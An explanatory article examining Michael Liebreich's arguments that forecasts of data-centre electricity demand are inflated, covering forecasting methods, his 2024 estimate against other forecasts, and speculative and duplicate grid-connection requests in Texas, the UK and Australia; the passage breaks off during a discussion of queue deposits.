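# Michael Liebreich on data-centre electricity forecasts and speculative grid requests

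## Who Liebreich is and how data-centre demand is forecast

Michael Liebreich is a British energy analyst and investor who argues that AI will need less electricity over the next few years than many forecasters expect. He founded New Energy Finance, a clean-energy research firm, in 2004 and sold it to Bloomberg in 2009. He is still a senior contributor to the firm, now called BloombergNEF. According to his company, Liebreich Associates, he trained as an engineer at Cambridge, ran New Energy Finance until 2014 and in 2020 started Cleaning Up, a podcast on energy and climate that he now co-hosts. He is also co-managing partner of EcoPragma Capital, which invests in young companies working on the move away from fossil fuels.

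Liebreich expects data centres' electricity demand to grow substantially, but far less by the early 2030s than the boldest forecasts or the queues of would-be customers for grid connections imply. His two main statements on the subject are a December 2024 essay for BloombergNEF, *Generative AI*, and an August 2026 episode of the podcast Cleaning Up, *AI Has An Electricity Problem*. In the episode, he talks with Arshad Mansoor, head of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for power companies, and the two make a bet on the outcome.

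Several of the podcast's sponsors have a financial interest in data-centre demand. They include the grid company National Grid, the utilities EDP and Octopus Energy, the equipment makers Schneider Electric, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and Wärtsilä, and investors such as KKR. Liebreich's own firm, EcoPragma, also sponsors the podcast. KKR and a partner agreed in late 2024 to invest up to $50 billion in AI data centres, as Liebreich mentioned in his essay. Most of these companies would sell or earn more if demand boomed, so his doubts don't obviously help them, although an investor who has yet to buy may welcome a lower forecast.

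Data centres used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to Koomey (2026) in *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts*. In the United States, which has a high concentration of them, the share was about 4.4% in 2023, up from about 2% in 2020. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, reported in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, while total electricity use grew 3%.

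### Power, energy and capacity

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity. One gigawatt (GW) is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Energy is the amount used over a period, which analysts measure in terawatt-hours (TWh) at national scale. A year has 8,760 hours, so drawing one gigawatt continuously for a year uses 8.76 TWh.

A data centre's capacity is the most power it can draw by design. Its average draw is lower, because machines sit idle at times and operators keep some headroom. The load factor is the average draw divided by the capacity. For 10 GW of data centres with a load factor of 70%, the conversion runs as follows:

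- 10 GW × 0.70 = 7 GW of average draw
- 7 GW × 8,760 hours = 61,320 gigawatt-hours, or about 61 TWh a year

The choice of load factor changes the estimate considerably. Wilson, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running*, cite a load factor of 82% for large data centres served by Dominion, the main utility in Virginia, and a planning assumption of 80% at Duke Energy in the Carolinas. At 82%, the same 10 GW would use about 72 TWh. They also compared the growth in energy with the growth in peak demand across US utility forecasts, and found an implied load factor of 96% for the new demand. This is partly due to legitimate factors such as electric heating, which adds to winter use without raising the summer peak. But they suspect that some forecasters assume close to 100% for large new customers, which they consider unrealistic.

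It is also easy to make a mistake when converting annual energy use back into power. In 2024 the top of the IEA's range for growth in annual data-centre electricity use worldwide by 2030 was 390 TWh, and Liebreich wrote that less than 50 GW of extra power supply could meet it. Dividing 390 by 8.76 gives 44.5 GW, so his statement holds if the power stations run continuously. At a load factor of 70%, the data centres would have a capacity of about 64 GW. Comparing the 44.5 GW with a forecast of data-centre capacity would therefore be comparing an average with a maximum.

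A second source of confusion is what the gigawatts measure. In the Cleaning Up conversation, Mansoor and Liebreich used the same figure, 100 GW, for "new demand", data centres, installed capacity and "AI compute". New demand ordinarily includes every new use of electricity. Wilson and colleagues added up US utility forecasts, which show peak demand rising by 166 GW between 2025 and 2030. Data centres account for roughly 90 GW of that, and factories, oil and gas fields, electric vehicles and buildings make up the rest.

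Data-centre capacity includes the machines that handle email, video and cryptocurrency. AI compute covers only the machines that train and run AI models, and it is growing faster. Jones (2026), in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, reported that electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, about three times the rate for all data centres. A data centre also draws more power than its servers do, because cooling and power equipment use electricity too. According to Liebreich's essay, the average data centre in 2021 drew 1.5 times the power of its servers, and the best now draw about 1.1 times. So 10 GW of servers may need 11 to 15 GW at the grid connection.

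### Forecasts from chip sales

AI models run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) made by Nvidia. Forecasters can estimate electricity demand from the number of chips that analysts expect manufacturers to sell. They multiply that number by the power each chip draws and add an allowance for memory, networking and cooling. They then assign a share of the chips to each country and repeat the calculation for each year of the forecast.

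Liebreich cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip supply chain, that the three million AI chips due to ship in 2024 would need up to 4.2 GW, or 1,400 watts per chip. Nvidia's H100, the standard model at the time, draws 700 watts, so if most of the chips resembled it, the surrounding equipment accounted for about half of the total.

The method is widely used. The IEA used near-term AI server shipments as a key input to its 2025 forecast, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to 'more than double' by 2030*. BloombergNEF, the firm Liebreich founded, has also adopted a chip-based model. Walton (2026) reported its base case of about 118 GW of US demand by 2030 in *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*.

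Chip sales are a useful basis for forecasting demand because chips are expensive. Liebreich's essay prices 100,000 GPUs at about $4 billion, and few companies would place an order of that size casually. But a forecast that counts expected sales as demand will be too high if buyers cut their orders, or if the chips sit in storage waiting for a building and a grid connection. Multiplying by a chip's maximum power draw also pushes the forecast up. Counting only Nvidia's sales can make it too low, because that leaves out chips that Google and others design for themselves. Order books also reach only a few years ahead, so forecasts beyond that point rely on extrapolation.

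### Forecasts from connection requests and announced projects

Utilities mostly start their forecasts of data-centre demand from their own customers' requests. To get power for a new data centre, a developer files a connection request stating how much the site will need and from what date. The utility studies how the new load would affect its grid and may include the request in its demand forecast. EPRI does something similar from outside the utilities. For *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), its researchers collected state-by-state data on data centres in operation, under construction and announced, and built three scenarios in which data centres use between 9% and 17% of US electricity by 2030.

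Hardly any forecaster takes the requests at face value. Wilson and Meyer (2025), in *Forecasting for Large Loads*, reviewed more than two dozen forecasts for the Energy Systems Integration Group, a non-profit body of power engineers, and identified five things that a forecaster has to estimate:

- the share of projects that developers will complete
- the date on which each will start to draw power
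- the share of the requested power that it will draw at its peak
- the speed at which it will build up to that peak
- its load factor

Suppose utilities hold requests for 10 GW, developers complete half of that capacity, and demand at the finished sites peaks at 80% of the power requested for them. The forecast peak demand is 4 GW, and average demand is lower.

Utilities have little history from which to estimate these shares. In Texas, which has some, the state's grid operator found that data centres due in service between 2022 and 2024 drew only 49.8% of the power they had requested. Developers also file requests with several utilities for projects they mean to build only once, and a utility seldom knows about the other requests. The consultancy London Economics International (2025) argued for similar reasons that developers' business practices lead to over-forecasting. The method can also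 produce forecasts that are too low, because some utilities count only customers with signed contracts and omit those who have yet to sign but will need power within the forecast period.

Utilities' forecasts added up to about 90 GW of data-centre growth by 2030. Wilson and colleagues compared that total with an investment bank's projection from chip shipments, which gave 65 GW, and a database of scheduled projects, which held about 60 GW. They concluded that the utilities' total was probably about 25 GW too high. The comparison is rough, because the bank's projection dated from mid-2024 and the database may miss projects, but they found no market analyst whose figures came near 90 GW.

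### Forecasts from what can be built

Liebreich relies on another approach, estimating how much the grid, factories and workforce can deliver. A data centre needs a grid connection, transformers, generators, chips, high-speed memory, electricians and plumbers, and a shortage of any one of these delays the project. The forecaster therefore starts with the capacity added in the most recent year, estimates how fast the supply of the scarcest inputs can grow, and adds up the capacity that could be built each year.

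In the Cleaning Up conversation, Liebreich describes such a calculation by Jigar Shah, an American clean-energy financier. Shah started from about 2.5 GW of AI compute added in 2025 and assumed additions of 3 GW in 2026, 5 GW in 2027 and 7 GW in 2028. He assumed supply would keep growing quickly after that, which brought the total to 34 GW by 2030.

In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA reports that the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025. It expects a further fourfold rise by 2027, which will strain the supply of transformers and power electronics.

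This approach avoids counting projects that nobody could build. Its weakness is that it relies on an assumption about how fast supply can grow. High prices encourage manufacturers to open new factories, and developers find ways round a bottleneck. Many now plan to generate power on site. Such projects are only 9% of the planned US data centres that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie tracks, but a third of their capacity, according to Wilson and colleagues. A forecast that treats today's bottleneck as fixed will then be too low. It will be too high if the equipment exists but AI companies run short of money or customers, because the supply limit sets only the maximum that can be built.

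Mansoor also prefers evidence from suppliers to evidence from queues. He uses the order backlogs of gas-turbine and transformer makers, but his forecast is much higher than Liebreich's. They disagree mainly about how quickly supply can grow.

### Who relies on the forecasts, and what errors cost

Utilities use demand forecasts to decide which power stations and lines to build, and regional grid operators use them to check that supply will be adequate. Regulators use them when ruling on spending and customers' rates. Investors, who often look less far ahead, use them to value power companies and data-centre developers.

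All of them have to act early. In the United States, a large gas-fired power station takes about four years to plan and build, and an average overhead transmission line takes more than ten, according to *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Data centres take much less time to build, so a utility often has to commit money before it knows whether the customer will come.

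The same article describes a case in the Pacific Northwest where electricity demand fell short of forecasts. Demand there had grown by 7% a year for two decades, and forecasters in the late 1960s and early 1970s assumed that this growth would continue. A public power agency in Washington state began building five nuclear plants, but the energy shocks of the mid-1970s broke the trend. The agency finished one plant, and in 1983 it announced that it could not pay $2.25 billion of its bonds. Some electricity customers in the region are still paying for the unfinished reactors.

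A forecast that is too low leads to shortages. In August 2020 a heatwave pushed demand in California above what planners had prepared for. This, along with other failures, led grid operators to order power cuts that affected nearly half a million people. Planners had misjudged the weather rather than demand from new customers, but a grid with too few power plants would fail in the same way. Perhaps more commonly, the utility cannot connect a factory or a data centre on time, and the investment goes elsewhere.

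If a utility builds too much and the data centres do not cover the cost, its other customers pay through their bills, in some cases for decades. Demand growth that does arrive can lower prices, because it spreads the grid's fixed costs over more sales. Wilson and Meyer cite research showing that average inflation-adjusted electricity prices fell in the US states where demand grew fastest. An inflated forecast can also raise costs well before anything is built, because utilities and regional markets may have to secure more supply as soon as the forecast rises. Canary Media's *Questionable data center forecasts are driving up Ohio power bills* reports that critics in Ohio already blame ambitious data-centre forecasts for pressure on household bills.

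American policymakers have started to treat forecasting itself as a problem. In September 2025 the chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate power markets, asked grid operators how they screen large requests and avoid counting them twice. A year later the House of Representatives passed a bill to improve demand forecasting. EPSA, the power generators' trade association, welcomed it in *Better Load Forecasting Essential to Meeting Data Center Demand, Protecting Ratepayers* (2026). Utilities have mixed motives, because regulators generally let them earn a return on what they build, so a high forecast can support a larger investment plan. In *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, Martucci (2026) lists the utility profit model among the things that complicate attempts to weed out speculative projects.

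## Liebreich's 2024 estimate and his case against forecasts from chip sales

In the December 2024 essay, *Generative AI – The Power and the Glory*, Liebreich estimated that by 2030 the United States would add about 30 GW of data-centre capacity, slightly more than doubling what it had, and that all other countries together would add at most 15 GW. SemiAnalysis, whose chip-based forecast he thought the most detailed available, forecast that the US alone would need 76 GW of new power supply. He began his case for a lower figure with earlier forecasts that had failed.

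### Earlier alarms about computing and electricity

In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the digital economy could reasonably take half the output of the US grid within ten years. Data centres still used less than 2% of US electricity in 2011. Huber and Mills were counting more than data centres, but that doesn't explain so large a gap. According to Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the belief led the industry to build hundreds of power plants that nobody needed, and investors lost money. Lovins, a long-standing advocate of energy efficiency, gives the deadline for the prediction as 2020 rather than 2009, but the prediction was wrong on either date.

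The US Environmental Protection Agency made a more modest forecast in 2007. It told Congress that data centres had doubled their electricity use between 2000 and 2006, to about 1.5% of the national total, and might double it again by 2011. Their share stayed below 2%. Liebreich attributes this to the move to cloud computing, in which companies gave up their own server rooms and rented space in large shared data centres. Newer servers, economies of scale and better buildings brought efficiency gains of over 90%. The average data centre's total power draw fell from 2.7 times that of its servers in 2007 to 1.5 times in 2021.

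Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler, researchers at Huawei, forecast in 2015 that data centres would use up to 1,700 TWh worldwide by 2022, the top of their range and more than 6% of all electricity. The French foreign-policy institute Ifri (2025) puts the actual figure for 2022 at 460 TWh, including cryptocurrency. Even SemiAnalysis rejects forecasts of this kind. In its study *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) dismiss as alarmist a worst case from the same research in which data centres use 24% of the world's electricity by 2030. They explain that many such estimates multiply a guess about internet traffic by a guess about the power needed per unit of traffic.

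The last of the alarms came in 2017, when the World Economic Forum and Newsweek said that cryptocurrency mining could consume all the world's electricity by 2020. Liebreich attributes the prediction's failure to more efficient mining, regulation, the bursting of the crypto bubble, and Ethereum and other currencies adopting "proof of stake", which avoids the energy-intensive calculations. Ethereum switched only in September 2022, so its switch cannot explain why a prediction about 2020 failed. Mining also continued, and Lovins cites an official estimate that it used between 0.6% and 2.3% of US electricity in 2024.

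### How far the analogy carries

Liebreich grants that the trend in data-centre electricity use changed in 2020. Covid lockdowns pushed more activity online, the shift to the cloud was slowing, and data centres began replacing processors that drew 100 to 200 watts with GPUs for AI that drew up to 700. Ifri dates the change to about the same time, reporting that global use held at around 200 TWh a year until 2019, then climbed to 460 TWh in 2022. The later figure includes cryptocurrency, which may make the rise look steeper than it was.

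Two of the savings that made the earlier forecasts too high are now largely used up. One came from companies closing their own server rooms, which each company can do only once. The other came from reducing the ratio of a data centre's total draw to that of its servers, which cannot go below 1. The ratio's fall from 2.7 to 1.5 cut the total draw for a given set of servers by 44%. The best data centres are already at 1.1, and reaching 1 would save them another 9%. Patel and colleagues expect liquid cooling to bring the last worthwhile gains of this kind.

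The forecasting method has changed too. Patel and colleagues start with the power that the equipment needs. They calculate that an Nvidia H100 chip needs 1,389 watts, including its share of the processors, memory, storage and networking around it, so a cluster of 20,480 chips needs 28.4 MW. They assume that the equipment runs at 80% of that level on average and that cooling and other losses add 25%. These adjustments cancel out, so the cluster draws about 28.4 MW from the grid, or about 249,000 megawatt-hours a year. An outsider can check most of these inputs against real equipment. The main uncertainty is how many machines companies will buy, install and keep in use.

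So the history is a good reason to distrust dramatic extrapolations, but it doesn't show what percentage to subtract from a count of chips. Liebreich also chose only forecasts that were too high, though he is well aware that forecasts can be too low. In *Can Exponential Growth Save a Finite Planet?*, a Cleaning Up episode from late November 2024, he said of the spread of new technologies that "anybody who has bet against them being exponential has lost". He had clean energy in mind, not data centres.

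### The revenue gap

Forecasts based on chip sales assume that buyers can afford the chips. David Cahn, a partner at the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, estimated in June 2024 that technology companies would need $600 billion a year in AI revenue to justify the spending implied by Nvidia's sales forecasts. Nine months earlier, he had estimated $200 billion. He put near-term AI revenue at $100 billion at most, which left a shortfall of $500 billion a year.

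Liebreich calculated that $600 billion a year, spread over the billion or so best-connected people in the world, comes to $600 each, roughly a mobile-phone bill. If only the 100 million richest and heaviest users paid, they or their employers would have to pay $6,000 each. He thought both sums were possible but didn't expect the money to come out of existing budgets quickly. He was paying a few hundred dollars a year for AI tools and had used them perhaps 500 times to write the essay. He concluded that revenue might take a decade to justify the current level of investment.

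The revenue gap is weak evidence of how many chips companies will buy before 2030, because they can keep buying for years with money they did not earn from AI. Liebreich allows for this by describing two futures, one in which capital markets let the hyperscalers keep spending in the hope of dominating the market later, and one in which they don't. So far the markets have let them spend. SEforALL's *Three Numbers That Define AI's Energy Decade* puts the capital spending of the five largest hyperscalers at $400 billion in 2025, with more than $600 billion to follow in 2026. The revenue gap is therefore better evidence of a possible crash than of steady, slower growth, and Liebreich gives no probability for the crash.

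### Construction delays

Chips also need a building and a power supply. Liebreich's list of things that could delay data centres includes permits, environmental objections, and shortages of equipment, labour and grid connections. He could point to Dominion, which stopped making new connections in northern Virginia for several months in 2022, and to Ireland's grid operator, which halted new data centres in Dublin until 2028. Transformers were also scarce. According to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's staff report *Summer Energy Market and Electric Reliability Assessment* (2024), a large utility that used to wait 12 to 18 months for a replacement transformer now waited 18 to 36 months. For a smaller utility, the wait had gone from 10 months to between one and seven years.

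Such delays do happen, but they would have to be very large to bring SemiAnalysis's 76 GW down to 30 GW. The trade magazine OGN's *Digital Transformation* cites an IEA estimate that about 20% of planned data-centre projects to 2030 could run late. Even if all of those slipped past 2030, taking 20% off 76 GW would leave about 61 GW.

That figure may already include some of the discount. Patel and colleagues called the consensus on shipments "very wrong" and used their own chip-by-chip model, although Liebreich describes the SemiAnalysis model as based on the analyst consensus about Nvidia's sales. They combined their model with a database of more than 3,500 North American data centres, which included the progress of those under construction, and argued that a lack of data centres was holding back AI more than a lack of chips.

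Liebreich also discussed how long shortages last with the technology writer Azeem Azhar, his guest on the November podcast. Azhar argued that bottlenecks in solar power attract entrepreneurs who profit by removing them. Liebreich replied that he had once expected green hydrogen to become cheap, but the electrolysers that make it account for only 11% of its cost, and much of the rest goes on tanks, pipes and heat exchangers, which improve slowly. His point about delays has some force, because a data centre also combines chips that improve every year with heavy electrical equipment that doesn't.

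### Efficiency and the Jevons effect

Liebreich then argues that even if the chips sell and the buildings go up, better efficiency could hold down power demand. Nvidia claims to have improved its chips' energy efficiency 45,000-fold in eight years, measured per token, the unit of data that an AI model processes. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the example of a large model that took 15 MW to train on Hopper chips and 4 MW on their successor, Blackwell. That is a 73% cut, even though each Blackwell chip draws about 70% more power.

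These are a vendor's figures, and other measures show slower progress. Liebreich cites Koomey's Law, under which the energy efficiency of computing doubles every 18 months. According to the IEA's *What the data centre and AI boom could mean for the energy sector*, the efficiency of AI chips doubles every two and a half to three years. Over the six years to 2030, efficiency would improve 16-fold if it doubled every 18 months and fourfold if it doubled every three years.

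Liebreich's efficiency argument has a flaw as an objection to forecasts from chip sales. These forecasts count chips and their power draw. A 1,200-watt chip that does more work per watt still draws up to 1,200 watts, so if customers buy as many as the forecaster expects and keep them as busy, they get more computing for the same electricity. Efficiency lowers the forecast only if customers respond by ordering fewer chips or later models draw less power than the forecaster assumed. Fewer orders would be one more reason for sales to disappoint, a risk Liebreich had already counted. His argument works better against forecasts that start from how much AI people will use.

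Customers might not order fewer chips, because when a machine needs less energy for a task, the task becomes cheaper and people do more of it. Economists call this the Jevons effect. In Huang's example, use would have to grow 3.75-fold to cancel the energy saving.

Liebreich accepts part of this. In most areas, he writes, research finds that extra use offsets only a quarter to a third of the energy saved. On Huang's numbers, a rebound of one third would still leave power demand at about half its original level. But he thinks AI might be different, because large cuts in energy use and cost could act as "a powerful accelerator" of both AI and the wider economy, and he hopes they will. He says this in a passage on the economy that comes after his estimate, and he does not revise the estimate.

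Events since 2019 suggest that he was right to make the concession. According to Ifri, data centres' electricity use rose steeply despite better algorithms, more efficient chips and larger, more efficient buildings. This does not prove a Jevons effect, because demand might have grown as fast without those improvements, but it does mean that they failed to contain demand in the period most like the present.

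### The forecasts he compared

Liebreich compared his estimate with seven others, from the IEA, FERC, the consultancies Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and McKinsey, the bank Goldman Sachs, EPRI and SemiAnalysis. The table shows them as he reported them.

| Forecaster | Region | End year | Forecast | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | World | 2030 | 120 to 390 more (growth of 35% to 100%) | TWh a year |
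| FERC | US | 2030 | 21 to 35 more (growth of up to two thirds) | GW |
| BCG | US | 2030 | 7.5, up from 2.5 in 2022 | % of US electricity |
| Goldman Sachs | US | 2030 | 8, needing 47 GW of extra supply | % of US electricity |
| EPRI | US | 2030 | 9.1 in the highest of four scenarios | % of US electricity |
| McKinsey | World | 2030 | 240 more than in 2023 | GW |
| McKinsey | US | 2030 | up to 12 | % of US electricity |
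| SemiAnalysis | World | 2030 | about 1,500 in total, needing 100 GW of extra supply | TWh a year |
| SemiAnalysis | US | 2030 | nearly 15, needing 76 GW of extra supply | % of US electricity |
| Liebreich | US | 2030 | about 30 more | GW |
| Liebreich | Rest of world | 2030 | at most 15 more | GW |

Liebreich misstates FERC's forecast. FERC staff put US data-centre demand at 17 GW in 2022 and about 21 GW in 2024, and expected it to reach 35 GW by 2030. Utility Dive reported the forecast the same way at the time. A rise from 21 to 35 GW is growth of two thirds, as Liebreich says, but it adds only 14 GW. He seems to have mistaken the start and end points for a range of additions. FERC's staff took the 2030 figure from the property firm Newmark, and the estimates for 2023 and 2024 from a McKinsey article of January 2023, published less than two months after ChatGPT's release.

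BCG had updated its forecast by the time Liebreich wrote. In July 2024 it projected 60 to 90 GW of new US demand between 2023 and 2030, according to *Load Growth Is Here to Stay but Are Data Centers* (2024), a white paper from the energy consultancy E3. That is two to three times Liebreich's figure.

Liebreich's estimate is close to the highest of EPRI's four 2024 scenarios, which was the only one he quoted. The scenarios ranged from 4.6% to 9.1% of US electricity. Energy Central gives the highest as a rise from 152 TWh in 2023 to 403 TWh in 2030, an increase of 251 TWh. Liebreich's 30 GW of data centres would use 226 TWh a year at the 86% load factor that E3 assumes, or 263 TWh if they always ran at full capacity. That is several times the growth in EPRI's lowest scenario, in which demand rises by 3.7% a year and adds about 44 TWh.

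McKinsey forecast US demand of 80 GW in 2030, Latitude Media reported, some 59 GW above FERC's figure for 2024. It also expected demand in Europe to rise from 10 GW to 35 GW by 2030, according to ITPro's *Europe needs more energy and better grids to meet data center power demands in the age of AI*. That increase of 25 GW in Europe alone is well above the 15 GW Liebreich allowed for all countries outside the US combined. Earlier in 2024, Patel and colleagues had called McKinsey's estimates "laughably bad" because, they said, it simply picked a growth rate and repeated it.

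The SemiAnalysis entry matches its source on the global share, 4.5% of the world's electricity by 2030. Liebreich gives two dates for its forecast that US demand will grow by 250%, 2028 early in the essay and 2030 later. Patel and colleagues expected US capacity to triple between 2023 and 2027, which is closer to the earlier date.

### Where the 30 GW and 45 GW figures come from

Liebreich called the lowest forecasts, from the IEA and FERC, "hard to justify" because AI companies were using more chips and each chip drew more power. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 10,000 GPUs and GPT-4 on 25,000, Elon Musk's company xAI had just built a data centre with 100,000, and people in the industry were talking of a million before 2030. Nvidia's leading chip drew up to 400 watts in 2020 and 700 in 2022, and the next would draw up to 1,200. He therefore placed his estimate "somewhat above" those of the IEA and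 FERC, below those of BCG, EPRI and McKinsey, and well below that of SemiAnalysis.

The numbers don't quite fit that description. If FERC had expected an extra 21 to 35 GW, as he wrote, 30 GW would fall within its range. But FERC's report implies an extra 14 GW, and 30 GW is more than double that.

His worldwide total of 45 GW has a similar problem. Running at full load for a year, 45 GW uses 394 TWh, almost exactly the top of the IEA's range at the time (390 TWh). At a load factor of 86% it uses 339 TWh, and at 70% it uses 276 TWh, both well within the range he thought too low. Part of the difficulty is his wording, since he calls the US figure "capacity" and later calls the 45 GW "additional demand". The IEA itself soon went higher, projecting about 945 TWh of total use by 2030 in *Energy demand from AI*.

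Liebreich calls the 30 GW his "best estimate" and shows no calculation behind it. He doesn't say how much he deducted for weak revenue, delays or efficiency, and he gives no range. He doesn't state his starting point either, but if adding 30 GW slightly more than doubles capacity, it must be a little below 30 GW, whereas FERC's figure for 2024 was 21 GW of demand. His estimate is an experienced analyst's judgement of where the figure should fall among other people's forecasts. It was within the range given in a 2024 presentation for the Dallas Fed, the regional arm of the US central bank, which put expected US data-centre growth at 15 to 60 GW by 2030.

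The estimate also isn't based on connection queues. In 2024 Liebreich mentioned grid connections as a cause of delay, but he made no deduction for speculative or duplicate requests. He made his argument about such requests in his August 2026 conversation with Mansoor.

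## How connection queues come to exceed real demand

In the August 2026 Cleaning Up conversation, Liebreich argued that over the next five years companies will build only a very small fraction of the data-centre capacity for which they have requested connections. His main example was Texas, which by his figures has a 77 GW grid and 410 GW of requests queued. He complained that people treat the 410 GW as actual demand, when he thinks 10, 20 or 40 GW (2% to 10% of the queue) is more likely. He also cited the UK, where the queue is 50 GW and average demand, he said, is 40 GW.

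The UK example shows why planners need a good estimate of how many requests will go ahead. If 5 GW of the requests go ahead by 2032, UK demand will grow by about 12%, or 2% a year. Grids grew faster than that from the 1950s to the 1980s, and Liebreich thinks the industry should "just get on with it and build it". If all 50 GW go ahead, the country will have to more than double its grid. Mansoor guessed that about 5 GW would go ahead.

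### The Texas and UK figures

Liebreich's Texas figure comes from the state's grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). ERCOT's *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (2026) lists about 410 GW of requests from large electricity users on 26 March. About 87% of that came from data centres, so their part of the queue was nearer 360 GW. The figure was also out of date by the time the episode appeared. ERCOT's chief executive, Vegas, put the total at about 474 GW in June, with data centres making up about 90%, in *ERCOT Update* (2026).

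The queue had stood at only 63 GW at the end of 2024 and 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. It therefore grew more than sevenfold in about 18 months. Very little of it has become real demand so far. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* breaks down ERCOT's April count of 445.8 GW, which covers the years to 2033:

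| Stage | GW |
|---|---|
| No studies submitted to ERCOT | 321 |
| Under ERCOT's review | 93.7 |
| Technical requirements met | 22 |
| Approved to draw power, not yet operating | 3.2 |
| Drawing power | 5.9 |

Liebreich's figure for the size of the Texas grid is a little low. As of June 2026, the record for peak demand was 85.5 GW, set in August 2023, according to The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026). 410 GW is therefore 4.8 times the grid's peak instead of 5.3 times, but this doesn't affect his argument.

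Liebreich's figure for average UK demand looks too high. In an earlier episode of Cleaning Up, *Can We Stop Data Centres Breaking The Grid?* (2026), Steve Smith, head of strategy at National Grid, put peak demand on the UK transmission system at about 42 GW. Average demand must be well below the peak, so the UK queue is probably larger relative to demand than Liebreich said. He also underestimated the queue for the whole United States, guessing it was still about 500 GW. Stanciuc (2026), in *Texas has 474GW of data centre requests and no idea how many*, puts it at more than 700 GW.

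Liebreich gave no calculation or date for his Texas range of 10 to 40 GW. The top of the range is hard to reconcile with his view that the whole country will probably add about 50 GW by 2032, since 40 GW in Texas would leave only 10 GW for the other 49 states.

### How one project becomes several requests

A queue grows beyond real demand because filing a request costs little and can bring a large reward. The April count shows that developers in Texas could hold places for hundreds of gigawatts without having submitted a single study to ERCOT. A place in the queue is valuable even to a company with no customer, because investors will pay more for a site that may get power. Liebreich describes a developer about to float its portfolio on the stock market, or to sell 20% to 40% of it for billions of dollars. Such a developer has a strong incentive to add sites to the list, whether or not it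 expects to build on them.

Duplicate requests for a single project add to the excess. Liebreich criticises speculation in the conversation and does not mention duplicates, but Energy Central's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* attributes many of the Texas requests to hyperscalers "shopping multiple sites". These companies intend to build, so their duplicate requests are not speculative in the usual sense.

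Suppose a company wants one 500 MW data centre and doesn't know which of four utilities could connect it first, so it files a request with each. Each utility records a 500 MW request from a solvent customer with a real project. Together, the four requests add up to 2,000 MW of demand, four times what the company wants.

Utilities usually discount their forecasts for projects that fail, but that does not correct this. Suppose each utility knows that half of such projects never get built, so it counts 250 MW. The four forecasts add up to 1,000 MW, twice what the company could use. Each utility would have to count 125 MW or less, and it has no reason to unless it knows about the other three requests.

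Duplicates can also come from different companies. Oxford Economics' *Estimating Data Centre ‘Phantom Demand’* (2025) describes a prospective tenant that seeks proposals for a 200 MW site in a particular region by a particular date. Three developers bid for the contract, and each applies for a grid connection to support its bid. The grid company now has 600 MW of requests, although at most one of the developers will win the contract. A rule against one company filing twice would not prevent these duplicates.

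A planner who adds up the requests will overstate demand even if every developer has behaved sensibly. Cobler (2026), in *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy, grid regulators are close*, reports that recent Texas forecasts implied that the state would have to more than quadruple its energy production within six years. ERCOT, which produces those forecasts, says they are wrong because so many data centres have requested connections prematurely.

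### Phantom demand in Australia

Oxford Economics has made one of the more detailed attempts to measure the excess. In the first half of 2025, grid companies gave the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the country's main power markets, details of data-centre requests totalling 44 GW. Running continuously at the requested power, those data centres would use about as much electricity in a year as all the world's data centres used in 2024. Australia's existing data centres drew an average of 0.45 GW in the 2025 financial year.

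AEMO and Oxford Economics screened the requests in three stages. They first asked the grid companies which projects were credible, which removed 14 GW. They then applied AEMO's tests for large industrial customers, which cover the project's status, its progress towards a connection and the supporting evidence. Finally, where several developers appeared to be bidding for the same project, they kept only one request. This left 7.9 GW.

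Even 44 GW was more than AEMO's main scenario required. Existing data centres have room to grow from 3.9 TWh a year to 13 TWh, so new ones would account for about 25 TWh a year by the 2058 financial year. Oxford Economics calculates that 6 GW of new capacity, drawing 2.8 GW on average, would be enough. That is about one-seventh of the 44 GW, and Oxford Economics calls the rest "phantom demand".

The study separates projects that won't go ahead from the gap between the power requested and the power used. It assumes that data centres draw on average 48% of what they request, partly because developers ask for a margin above their expected peak. That gap accounts for just over a tenth of the difference between the 44 GW and the expected draw, and removing unlikely projects accounts for almost 90%. But Oxford Economics gives one combined result for the industrial-customer tests and the search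 for duplicates, so its figures don't show how much of the excess comes from double counting.

The estimate that six sevenths of the projects will be abandoned is also a forecast, and a scenario with faster growth would have counted fewer projects as phantoms. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, commissioned the briefing, though AEMO commissioned the forecasts behind it. Amazon has its own data centres to connect and would presumably benefit if grid companies removed weaker projects from the queue.

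If the same proportion of requests were real elsewhere as in Australia, about 59 GW of the 410 GW in Texas would go ahead, well above Liebreich's range. In the UK it would be about 7 GW, close to Mansoor's guess. The comparison is crude because the share of weak projects depends on how easy it is to file a request with each grid. It suggests that Liebreich is right to apply a very large discount, but that his discount for Texas is larger than the Australian evidence supports.

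### The dispute over deposits

Mansoor replied to the Texas example by saying that the US had already cleaned up its queues far more than the UK, which was only starting. He said the easy way to do this is to ask developers for money. One requesting 500 MW should put down $5 million, and "just that one thing cleans up the queue". He told Liebreich that the typical charge varied by state but was about $2 million to $5 million for a project of that size, or $4,000 to $10,000 per megawatt.

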